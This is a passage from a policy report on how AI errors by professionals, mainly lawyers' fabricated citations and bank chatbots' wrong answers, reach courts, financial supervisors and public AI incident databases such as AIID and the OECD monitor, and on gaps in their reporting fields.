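The database is least informative about which software was used. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found only 117 that name a tool. The rest are like drug safety reports that don't identify the drug. About half of the 117 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These counts don't show that ChatGPT is more error-prone than the legal products, because far more people may be using it and lawyers may be more willing to admit using one than the other.

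In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) infers from the opinion that the lawyer used the tool after August 2025. The court warned that such errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

The main rules in these cases do not require anyone to tell the vendor of a tool such as CoCounsel about a fabricated citation, whereas a hospital has ten working days to inform the manufacturer when a medical device injures a patient. Rule 11 concerns what lawyers certify to the court, and Rule 3.3, the professional rule on candour, forbids them to knowingly make false statements to the court or leave such statements uncorrected. A contract or another rule might require lawyers to notify the vendor, and a firm that has just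 paid a fine has an obvious reason to complain to its supplier.

Courts send their rulings to people who can act on the lawyer's conduct. Castel's sanctions in *Mata* required letters to the client and the judges falsely credited with the fabricated opinions, the *Couvrette* order went to the Oregon State Bar, and the *Fivehouse* court had its order served on the local US Attorney. Adding the vendor as a recipient would take almost no effort. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the opposing side immediately and to disclose the source of the error. Vendors could at least read those disclosures in the public file.

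The vendor most needs to hear about a fabricated citation when the lawyer is not to blame. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case. The court found that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, called the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. That was fair to the lawyer, but a system designed to punish lawyers has little more to do once a court finds that the fault lies elsewhere.

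### Whether sanctions deter false citations

US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, even as courts imposed increasingly large penalties. A federal court in Indiana, cited by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, had already concluded in February 2025 that smaller sanctions were not deterring lawyers.

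A rough calculation suggests why fines might not work well. Suppose one in 50 of the cases a chatbot cites is false, and courts fine the lawyer for a fifth of those. With Oregon's fine of $500, leaving a citation unchecked costs the lawyer $2 on average, while spending five minutes checking it costs $25 at $300 an hour. Even the total in *Couvrette*, about $4,800 for each false case or quotation, would raise the average cost of not checking only to $19. The *Couvrette* judge added the defendants' fees partly because a lawyer could decide that a known fine was worth paying.

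But lawyers also risk losing their licence, their client's case and their reputation, which probably matter more to most of them than a few thousand dollars. The rise in cases doesn't prove that sanctions failed, because there might have been several times as many false citations without *Mata*, which became widely known among lawyers. The fall in 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions worked either, since better models could explain it. To separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models, researchers would have to compare similar lawyers, using similar tools, in courts with different penalties.

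Sanctions are less effective against people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and often cannot pay. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such people in the US whom courts had ordered to pay money since the second half of 2023, a small fraction of those in the database. Charlotin told its reporter that hallucinations are often only one of several reasons for these penalties, because many of those penalised also have a history of vexatious lawsuits.

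### Rules that require citations to be checked

Some courts have tried to prevent these errors with new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The rule might not have helped in *Doiban*, where the staff believed their search results came from legitimate sources and could have certified in good faith that no AI had supplied the citations.

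A rule about the citations themselves avoids this difficulty. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It applies whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a search engine or a human assistant. Lawyers already had much the same duty, but stating it separately makes it harder to overlook and reaches people who represent themselves and have never heard of Rule 11. Courts can impose stricter terms on those who have filed false citations. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit required certifications from the sanctioned firm for two years.

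Checking citations is harder for people who cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues note that many US opinions are available only on paid services, whereas most Canadian rulings are free on the website CanLII. They recommend free access to all opinions and clearer instructions for people without lawyers. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, already offers free tools for checking citations against court records.

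Courts could also check citations automatically. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs, most of them from real federal appeals between 2012 and 2021, and inserted five kinds of error. They then let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web for each citation:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% |
| Citation that leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
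| Real case that does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| Inaccurate quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often omit the official page breaks. The software also found more than ten real mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs, which predate language models. These percentages do not measure how often the software would wrongly flag a lawyer's work, which a court would need to know before relying on it.

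Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could use software to screen documents at or before filing and have clerks examine whatever it flags. A court that screened every brief could also calculate what share contained false citations, including citations that no opponent would have challenged, and track whether that share went up or down.

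## How errors in financial services reach a supervisor

A chatbot's wrong answer to a bank customer appears in a private chat, unlike a fabricated citation in a public court file, which an opponent has a reason to look up. A supervisor may learn of the wrong answer from a complaint, a report by the firm or an examination of the firm's records. All of these channels are older than language models.

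Suppose an American bank's chatbot wrongly tells 2,000 customers over two months that they can withdraw money early from a fixed-term account at no charge. Of these customers, 300 withdraw their money and pay a penalty of $150 each, or $45,000 in total. Thirty of those 300 complain.

### The complaint

Most of the 30 would complain to the bank first. If an employee refunds the penalty, the bank's record may show only a waived fee. A customer who gets no refund can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that opened a public complaint database in 2012. She picks a product and an issue from lists, names the company and describes what happened. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which generally has 15 days to respond.

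This customer would probably file her complaint under certificates of deposit (fixed-term accounts) and a problem with a fee. The database has no field for whether a chatbot was involved. She can mention the chatbot in her description, but the CFPB publishes descriptions only with the customer's consent.

An analyst therefore has to search the text of complaints. The CFPB drew on complaints for a 2023 report on chatbots in banking, which described customers stuck in repetitive exchanges with a bot that neither understood them nor passed them to a human. Those customers knew what had gone wrong, but someone who received a fluent wrong answer may write only that "the bank" told her there was no fee. The CFPB received more than three million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reports, so a handful about one chatbot would be easy to miss.

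The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry-funded body that oversees brokers in the United States. Its Rule 4530 requires them to send it statistics and summaries of customers' written complaints by the 15th of the month after each quarter. FINRA's *Rule 4530 Reporting Requirements* lists what each entry must contain, including a product code, a problem code, the dates, the branch and the disputed amount. FINRA uses the data to decide which firms, offices and people to investigate.

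None of these fields identifies a model. Suppose a broker's AI assistant misdescribes a corporate bond and an adviser recommends the bond on that basis. FINRA's *Problem and Product Codes* (2014) told firms to choose the product most prominent in the complaint, which here is the bond. The firm would probably file the problem under the code that FINRA (2020) added for recommendations not in a customer's best interest. The firm must also mark whom the complaint relates to. The options include the adviser, the firm and an affiliate, but not a software vendor, so the case would look like bad advice from a person in FINRA's data.

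In the UK, a firm has eight weeks to answer most complaints. A dissatisfied customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and publishes its final decisions without customers' names. Firms also send complaints data to the FCA, the conduct regulator, grouped by product and broad cause, again with no category for AI. The ombudsman's decisions are more promising, because a researcher could search them for mentions of chatbots, much as Charlotin searches court rulings for hallucinations.

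### The firm's own log

The best evidence of what the customer saw is usually the firm's own record of the chat. FINRA's latest annual oversight report, published in December 2025, encourages brokers to keep that record. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's previous annual report was much less specific about monitoring.

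These are most of the details missing from device reports and sanctions rulings. With such a log, the bank in the example could search for questions about early withdrawal and find the 1,970 customers who received the wrong answer but never complained. It could also count all the customers who asked and calculate an error rate. But the bank would have to know what to search for, because a chat log, like a log of an AI scribe's notes, doesn't show which answers were wrong.

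FINRA suggests that firms consider the logging but doesn't require it, although its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. US brokers must already keep business communications for at least three years, so a chatbot's messages to clients should be on record, but the documents it retrieved or the vendor's settings at the time may not have been kept.

Logs are also harder to interpret when firms use AI agents. FINRA's report covers agents for the first time and warns that a long chain of actions can be hard to reconstruct. If an agent reads a client's instruction, looks up her holdings and sells the wrong fund, the record of the sale won't show which step failed. Debevoise notes that FINRA encourages firms to track agents' data access, actions and decisions.

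### What a firm has to report

The log stays inside the firm unless something triggers a report. FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* gives brokers 30 calendar days to report specified events, such as a written complaint that alleges theft or forgery, or a customer's claim that the firm settles for more than $25,000. A broker must also report within 30 days after it concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that it has broken a financial law or rule. For the firm's own violations, FINRA expects a report only if the effect is or could be widespread, or if a material failure of the firm's systems or practices involved many customers, multiple errors or significant sums.

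If the bank in the example were a broker, 2,000 identical wrong answers might well meet that test. But a language model can also make 2,000 different mistakes, each costing one customer a little money. Unless someone connects them, the firm has only small complaints and no reason to think its systems have failed. Even if the firm reports an event, the model would appear only in the written details, because the form has no separate field for AI.

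Banks have a much shorter deadline of 36 hours for reporting serious security incidents, according to Pape (2026) in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The rule covers harm to computer systems or their data that seriously disrupts a bank's business, so it would not normally apply to a chatbot that stays online but misstates a penalty.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has the most detailed thresholds. Article 19 requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to report major technology incidents to their national supervisor. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or meets at least two of these criteria:

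| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, other financial firms and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial firms that use it; or more than 10% of daily transactions by number or value |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for an important function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
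| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, likely loss of clients or failure to meet regulatory requirements |
| Data | Loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the business or its compliance |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 |

The firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. All but the very smallest firms must also count two or more lesser incidents within six months as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria.

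A European bank with the faulty chatbot could meet two criteria quite easily, because the error lasted two months and customers complained repeatedly. But an incident must also, by definition, compromise the security of the firm's network and information systems. The bank could plausibly argue that its systems were running normally and the chatbot only gave a wrong answer. A supervisor might reply that a false statement about an account is a failure of the service's integrity, but a bank that accepts the narrower reading will not send the report that would start this discussion. The standard categories for an incident's cause, such as system failure and human error, also do not single out AI.

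UK rules depend less on numerical thresholds. A firm must tell the FCA immediately about matters such as a significant breach of the FCA's rules or a problem that could cause serious detriment to customers. A persistent chatbot error could fall under this duty even if it affected no one's security, but the firm has to judge how serious the error is.

The FCA has chosen not to write special rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, mainly the Consumer Duty and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. In late 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it would not pursue firms every time something went wrong. A committee of MPs criticised this approach in January 2026 as "wait and see" and asked for guidance by the end of the year on how the existing rules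 apply to AI. The FCA started a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance the same month.

The duty to monitor outcomes is particularly useful for surveillance because it applies even if nobody complains. For example, it should lead a bank to ask why if 300 customers suddenly break their fixed terms. But many firms in the UK's AI survey reported no ongoing monitoring.

### Model risk management

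Banks also have their own way of catching faulty models, called model risk management. It developed around models that estimate numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The bank keeps an inventory of its models with enough information to understand the risks of each. It validates a model, normally before first use, by examining the design and comparing the output with real results. It then monitors whether the model still works as customers and markets change. The people who challenge the model should have the expertise to find its faults and enough independence and standing to get them fixed.

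If a credit model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 450 do, the bank can tell that the prediction was wrong without reopening any loan files. When a chatbot answers a question about a withdrawal penalty, there is no such result to compare the answer with, so someone has to read the contract. Models bought from a vendor are harder still to check, because the vendor may not reveal the code, data or methods.

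In the United States, the main guidance on model risk no longer covers language models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued jointly on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI because the agencies consider both novel and rapidly changing. Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to determine what controls such tools need. The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

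American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. But the old guidance never suited chatbots. Like the new text, it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which poorly describes software that drafts a letter. Banks that applied the old guidance to language models anyway can continue to do so voluntarily, but banks that never did have less reason to start.

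The agencies said they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the request would come "in the near future". There was no sign of the request by early December.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out (OCC, 2026). It ranks risk by what could go wrong rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

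Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists several surveillance measures. A bank may keep an inventory of its AI systems, monitor for rare errors that could cause material harm as well as for average performance, and include incidents and compensation paid to customers in its internal reports. Nearly every item is worded with "may" or "could", and the framework creates no requirements for banks. Still, an examiner who asks for a list of AI-related customer refunds might find the withdrawal error, and a bank that expects the request has a reason to keep such a list.

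### What examiners look for

Examination is the only channel that doesn't depend on a customer or firm deciding to report. Examiners can demand logs, test results and vendor contracts. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now include questions on AI governance, vendors and kill switches in every routine examination. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published a new set of AI questions, documents and risk tiers for them in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

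Financial supervisors probably have more pressing concerns about AI than wrong answers to customers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) describes supervisors worried about cyberattacks and rogue agents. US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and could control autonomous systems, while European regulators were pressing for better recovery plans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists AI threats among its 2027 examination priorities for investment advisers and brokers, alongside fee conflicts and complex products, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

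An examiner who reads a small sample of chats is likely to miss a rare error, just as a small test before release would. So it makes sense for examiners to focus on whether the bank looks for errors itself, but that works only if they can press a bank that doesn't. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Her argument concerned AI-related risks in general, but an examiner might want to criticise a bank for keeping no record of its chatbot's mistakes, even if no one can yet prove harm.

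### The cases that became public

The best-known AI error in professional advice was found without any of these channels. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague of his but on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and he found about 20 errors in total, including false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

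Rudge alerted the press. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's had stopped the errors, which came out because the government had put the document online and a reader happened to know the work of an author it cited. If Deloitte had written the same review for a bank's board, a reader like Rudge would never have seen it.

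In a similar Canadian case in November 2025, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a provincial health workforce plan. Deloitte had written the plan for the province for about C$1.6 million. The firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI for a small number of the citations.

Journalists have also looked for errors. In early 2024 a Washington Post columnist put 16 tax questions to the AI assistants in two US tax preparation products. TurboTax's assistant gave wrong or irrelevant answers to more than half, and H&R Block's was unhelpful on more than 30%. Both products have probably changed a great deal since. Bloomberg, the financial news company, had to correct at least three dozen AI-written article summaries in the first three months of 2025. Those errors became public because Bloomberg had published the summaries.

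Accounting has produced few known cases, but it is unclear whether anyone would have noticed others. The UK's audit regulator reported in June 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally measure how automated tools, some of them using AI, affected audit quality.

The clearest account of a model failure inside a financial firm concerns quantitative trading models, an older technology than language models. In January 2025 the SEC fined two related Two Sigma investment companies $90 million. Employees knew by 2019 that staff could alter the firm's trading models without approval, but the firm did not fix the weakness until 2023. In the meantime an employee changed more than a dozen models, and some clients' funds earned less as a result. Two Sigma repaid them $165 million. Outsiders learned of the problem only years after staff did, even though the models' returns were measurable and the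 firm specialised in modelling.

### Why so few cases are public

Publicly documented cases of a language model misleading a bank's or broker's customers are scarce, especially compared with the more than 2,000 court rulings in Charlotin's database. Finance may have had fewer harmful errors. According to FINRA's report, brokers use generative AI mostly to summarise documents, and many bank chatbots choose from answers that staff have approved. Few firms in the UK survey used AI agents to communicate with customers. These limited uses would explain a shortage of misled customers but not of faulty summaries, which reach customers through an adviser with no sign of where they came from.

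Some cases stay out of public view because US banks generally may not disclose what examiners find, firms often settle complaints privately, and the law limits what the FCA can publish about individual firms. But the CFPB's complaint database and the UK ombudsman's decisions are public, and they have not produced a well-known list of AI errors either.

Public cases may be scarce because complaint forms have no field for recording that a model was involved. This explanation is the easiest to verify, since the forms are public. The missing field also has a wider effect than confidentiality, because it can keep cases from the regulator as well as the public. FINRA receives every broker's complaint data but could not use the codes to count the complaints that involve a model. The scarcity of public cases is therefore poor evidence that errors are rare. A careful search of the CFPB's published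 complaint descriptions and the ombudsman's decisions would be a better test, though it would miss customers who did not know that a model had answered them.

Adding a field doesn't have to take long. The SEC adopted its best-interest rule for brokers in June 2019, and FINRA was using a complaint code for it by July 2020. A code for AI would work only if firms checked their logs before choosing it, because customers often can't tell them whether AI was involved.

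## Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect only reports of AI failures. They get most of their information from the news, so they mainly cover errors that journalists hear about.

In April 2026 several public databases of AI incidents had the same error to record. On 9 April the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers found mistakes in it, and on 18 April the firm apologised to the judge for errors that included AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm had policies and training on AI, but its lawyers had not followed them. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a second review also missed the errors.

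### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone can submit a news story or document through a web form, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The database has two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and its founder, Sean McGregor. It lists Atherton as the contributor of 902 new incidents, probably more than half the total.

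*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown? Did the AI help cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it? Did the event cause harm or nearly cause it? Does at least one source support the account?

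Under the guide, a fabricated citation normally counts only once it enters a court filing or another document with consequences. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion counts because the firm filed it, but a private draft that a lawyer corrects in time does not. A near miss counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. It would probably count if a pharmacist stopped a daily dose of methotrexate, but probably not if a doctor restored a missing allergy before signing a note, because the note was still a draft.

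Editors attach each source to an incident as a report, so three articles about one court motion make one incident with three reports. A later fine or apology also belongs to the original incident. Editors can group separate events as variants, but only if the same AI system caused similar harm for similar reasons. The guide advises against grouping events when the system is unknown. Most of the court rulings on fabricated citations don't name the tool, so the database can't easily show that one product keeps making the same mistake.

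*Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors* is incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database. Atherton edited it and attached reports from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian. Its number is higher than those of two incidents from 17 June, so if the editors number incidents in order, they added it about two months after the press coverage. The page also lists three incidents that software selected as similar by comparing texts: a defamation case about autocomplete, a fatal Tesla crash and hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar. None of them is about a court filing, though many incidents in the database are.

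The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its incident numbers have since reached at least 1,783 (AI Incident Database, *Large language model developers*), but there may be slightly fewer separate incidents because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models for the work that AIID's editors do by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

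1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. It passes on about 1,000 events a day that involve AI.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
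4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, summary and details such as the type and severity of harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and o3-mini decides whether any of them should be grouped with the new event.

The OECD's AI incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that its models are likely to treat later articles as a separate event. This limit suits a car crash better than a court case. A single brief with a false citation could become three entries, because the citation, its discovery and the fine may each make the news months apart.

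A single entry can cover more than one case. The OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) combines sanctions from at least two states. Another entry, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), is based on a general story about lawyers' use of AI. The number of entries is therefore not a count of filings, lawyers or fines.

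The size of the OECD monitor is also hard to determine. Its total was about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest item was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when its newest item was from 16 September. The OECD has been reclassifying entries from before November 2024, which might explain the drop. The monitor's methodology page gives two different figures for new incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

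The monitor's entry on the bankruptcy motion, the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), differs from AIID's in several ways:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 April, when the firm filed the motion | 21 April, when the press reported it |
| Author of the summary | A named editor | A language model |
| AI system | The firm's "AI-assisted legal drafting workflow" | An unnamed AI system |
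| Developer | Unidentified | Unidentified |
| Who was harmed | The court, the opposing law firm, clients, liquidators and parties to the case | "Business" |
| Type of harm | Described in the summary | "Reputational" and "Public interest" |
| Industry | Law firms | "Other" |

The AIID entry is more useful for studying this case, but the OECD's fixed categories make it easier to compare thousands of cases, provided that the models assign those categories well. A researcher looking for errors at law firms could miss this case by filtering the monitor by industry. Filtering by its business function, "Compliance and justice", would work better.

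The model's reason for including the case, that the false citations violated "legal and professional standards", is also debatable. This is a much broader test than the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. An editor might have reached the same decision by arguing that false citations threaten the right to a fair hearing, but the model's output did not include that argument.

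The monitor and AIID also treat complaints about medical errors differently. The monitor has an entry on the complaints about Abridge's software at Kaiser Permanente. AIID normally excludes general complaints that nobody can trace to particular events, so its editors would probably file the same story as an "issue", their term for a risk that has not yet led to a known incident.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

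In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, so that governments and databases could describe them in the same way. It has 29 criteria. The main ones cover:

- the incident itself, including its title, description, date and country
- the harm, including its type and severity, and whether it happened or only could have
- the people affected
- the industry and business function in which someone used the AI
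- the data, the model, and the task the system was performing

The monitor already uses some of these fields, including country, industry and affected stakeholders. News stories usually include this information, but are much less likely to include the model version or the documents that a research tool retrieved. The OECD is developing a form for submitting incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and supervisors' decisions. A hospital or law firm could supply technical details that a journalist doesn't have, if it kept them and was willing to share them.

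### MIT's tracker and AIAAIC

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to classify them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. Once AIID has accepted a case like Sullivan & Cromwell's and merged any duplicates, the model uses the attached reports to classify the case by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The tracker makes AIID easier to search but has the same gaps, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence of a trend.

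AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a separate collection that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. As its name suggests, it covers more than harmful events. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, named it among five such databases and observed that they relied mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and unsteady donations.

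### How many entries concern professional work

AIID's recent additions give a rough idea of how often these databases record errors by professionals who use language models. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the titles of all 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Ten of them, about 7%, concern AI errors in the work of lawyers, prosecutors or a tribunal. They include Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, *Lnu v. Blanche* and *United States v. Farris*. Another incident, outside these ten, concerns a KPMG report with allegedly invented citations.

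None of the titles describes a clinician, bank or broker using a language model. The closest medical cases involve a surgical navigation system and a pastor whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from seeking care. Clinical notes and bank chats, unlike court filings, are rarely public, so journalists seldom hear of errors in them.

Even legal errors are mostly missing from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Charlotin's database has 435 rulings from the second quarter of 2026 alone, and some of AIID's ten cases date from 2024 or 2025.

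The 7% is also a poor guide to other periods because it depends on what the editors were researching. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says that reports of AI-generated videos around its election led him to search the local press and work backwards. His search preserved cases that people abroad would otherwise have overlooked, but it also gave Kosovo more entries in three months than all the professional errors in law. An Atherton roundup for the three months to January listed 108 new incidents, and the rise to 148 partly reflects his Kosovo search, so it can't be read simply as a rise in harm.

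### How reliable the classifications are

Even when a database has recorded an incident, people disagree about how to classify it. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents. Their agreement, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31 out of a possible 1 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

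The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared the answers of eight language models with the agreed ones. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, the general type of risk and its cause. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications.

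This is weaker evidence for the models than it seems. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which they tested them. They also compared the models with an agreed answer but the reviewers with each other. An agreed answer is usually less erratic than one person's opinion, so a model no better than a human could score higher. Agreement among the reviewers on severity was also so low that matching it means little. The researchers plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. Until then, readers should be cautious about charts of "severe" AI incidents, whether a person or a model assigned the ratings.

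Expert review on a larger scale has proved difficult. Georgetown's CSET had two people classify each incident independently, with further checks before publication. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents, only 214 of which had CSET's harm classifications. They concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, the severity of the harm and the technical details is unavoidable. Even careful coders can't tell which model Sullivan & Cromwell used, for example, if the sources don't name it.

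### Press attention or lessons from cases

A fair objection to these databases is that they measure press attention more than harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The OECD has also observed that incidents make up a shrinking share of all AI news, but that share could fall just because newspapers wrote more about other AI topics, such as companies' profits.

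A category's share of the incidents in a database can also mislead, because it can fall when other categories grow. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents caused by AI's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Models improved over those years, but about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. If a database recorded 100 errors among 200 incidents one year and 100 among 400 the next, because reports of deepfakes had increased, the share of errors would halve even though the number of errors stayed the same.

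AIID's editors largely accept this criticism. They warn in their guide that the database favours wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news, and may under-represent events inside private organisations. They tell researchers not to use the counts as safety rates or treat a lack of entries as evidence of safety. They see the database as a way to learn from past failures and avoid repeating them. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as its model, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studies its accidents.

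For deployers, this defence is reasonable. A law firm that reads incident 1558 learns that another firm filed false citations despite having written policies on AI, so it has good reason to test whether its own lawyers follow the rules. One case is enough to teach that, however many similar cases the press missed. But the vendor of the tool learns almost nothing, because the entry doesn't identify the product, the prompt or the cause of the error. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that aviation databases draw on extensive investigations by specialist teams. AIID's editors, by contrast, work from published accounts and have no power to demand a firm's logs.

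People can learn from an incident database only if it contains relevant cases. A hospital that wants to know how AI scribes fail would find little in the recent additions to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and would learn far more from published tests of scribes.

TIME reports that Simon Mylius, who developed MIT's classifier, is working with AIID and others to make better use of the counts by adapting methods from disease surveillance to such noisy data. McGregor wants governments to collect safety statistics. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he told Bloomberg Government that without them, people will blame even the most responsible AI company for harm done by the least responsible one.

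## Laws that require reports of serious AI incidents

Several new laws can force companies to report errors, which the editors of an incident database cannot do. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that sell AI for certain sensitive uses to report incidents that seriously harm even one person. Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most capable models and mostly concern catastrophes. A wrong dose or a fabricated citation usually falls outside all of these laws, because the product's use isn't on the EU's list of sensitive uses and the harm is too small for the state laws.

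### What the AI Act requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which for most professional products is the vendor. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a loan.

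The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

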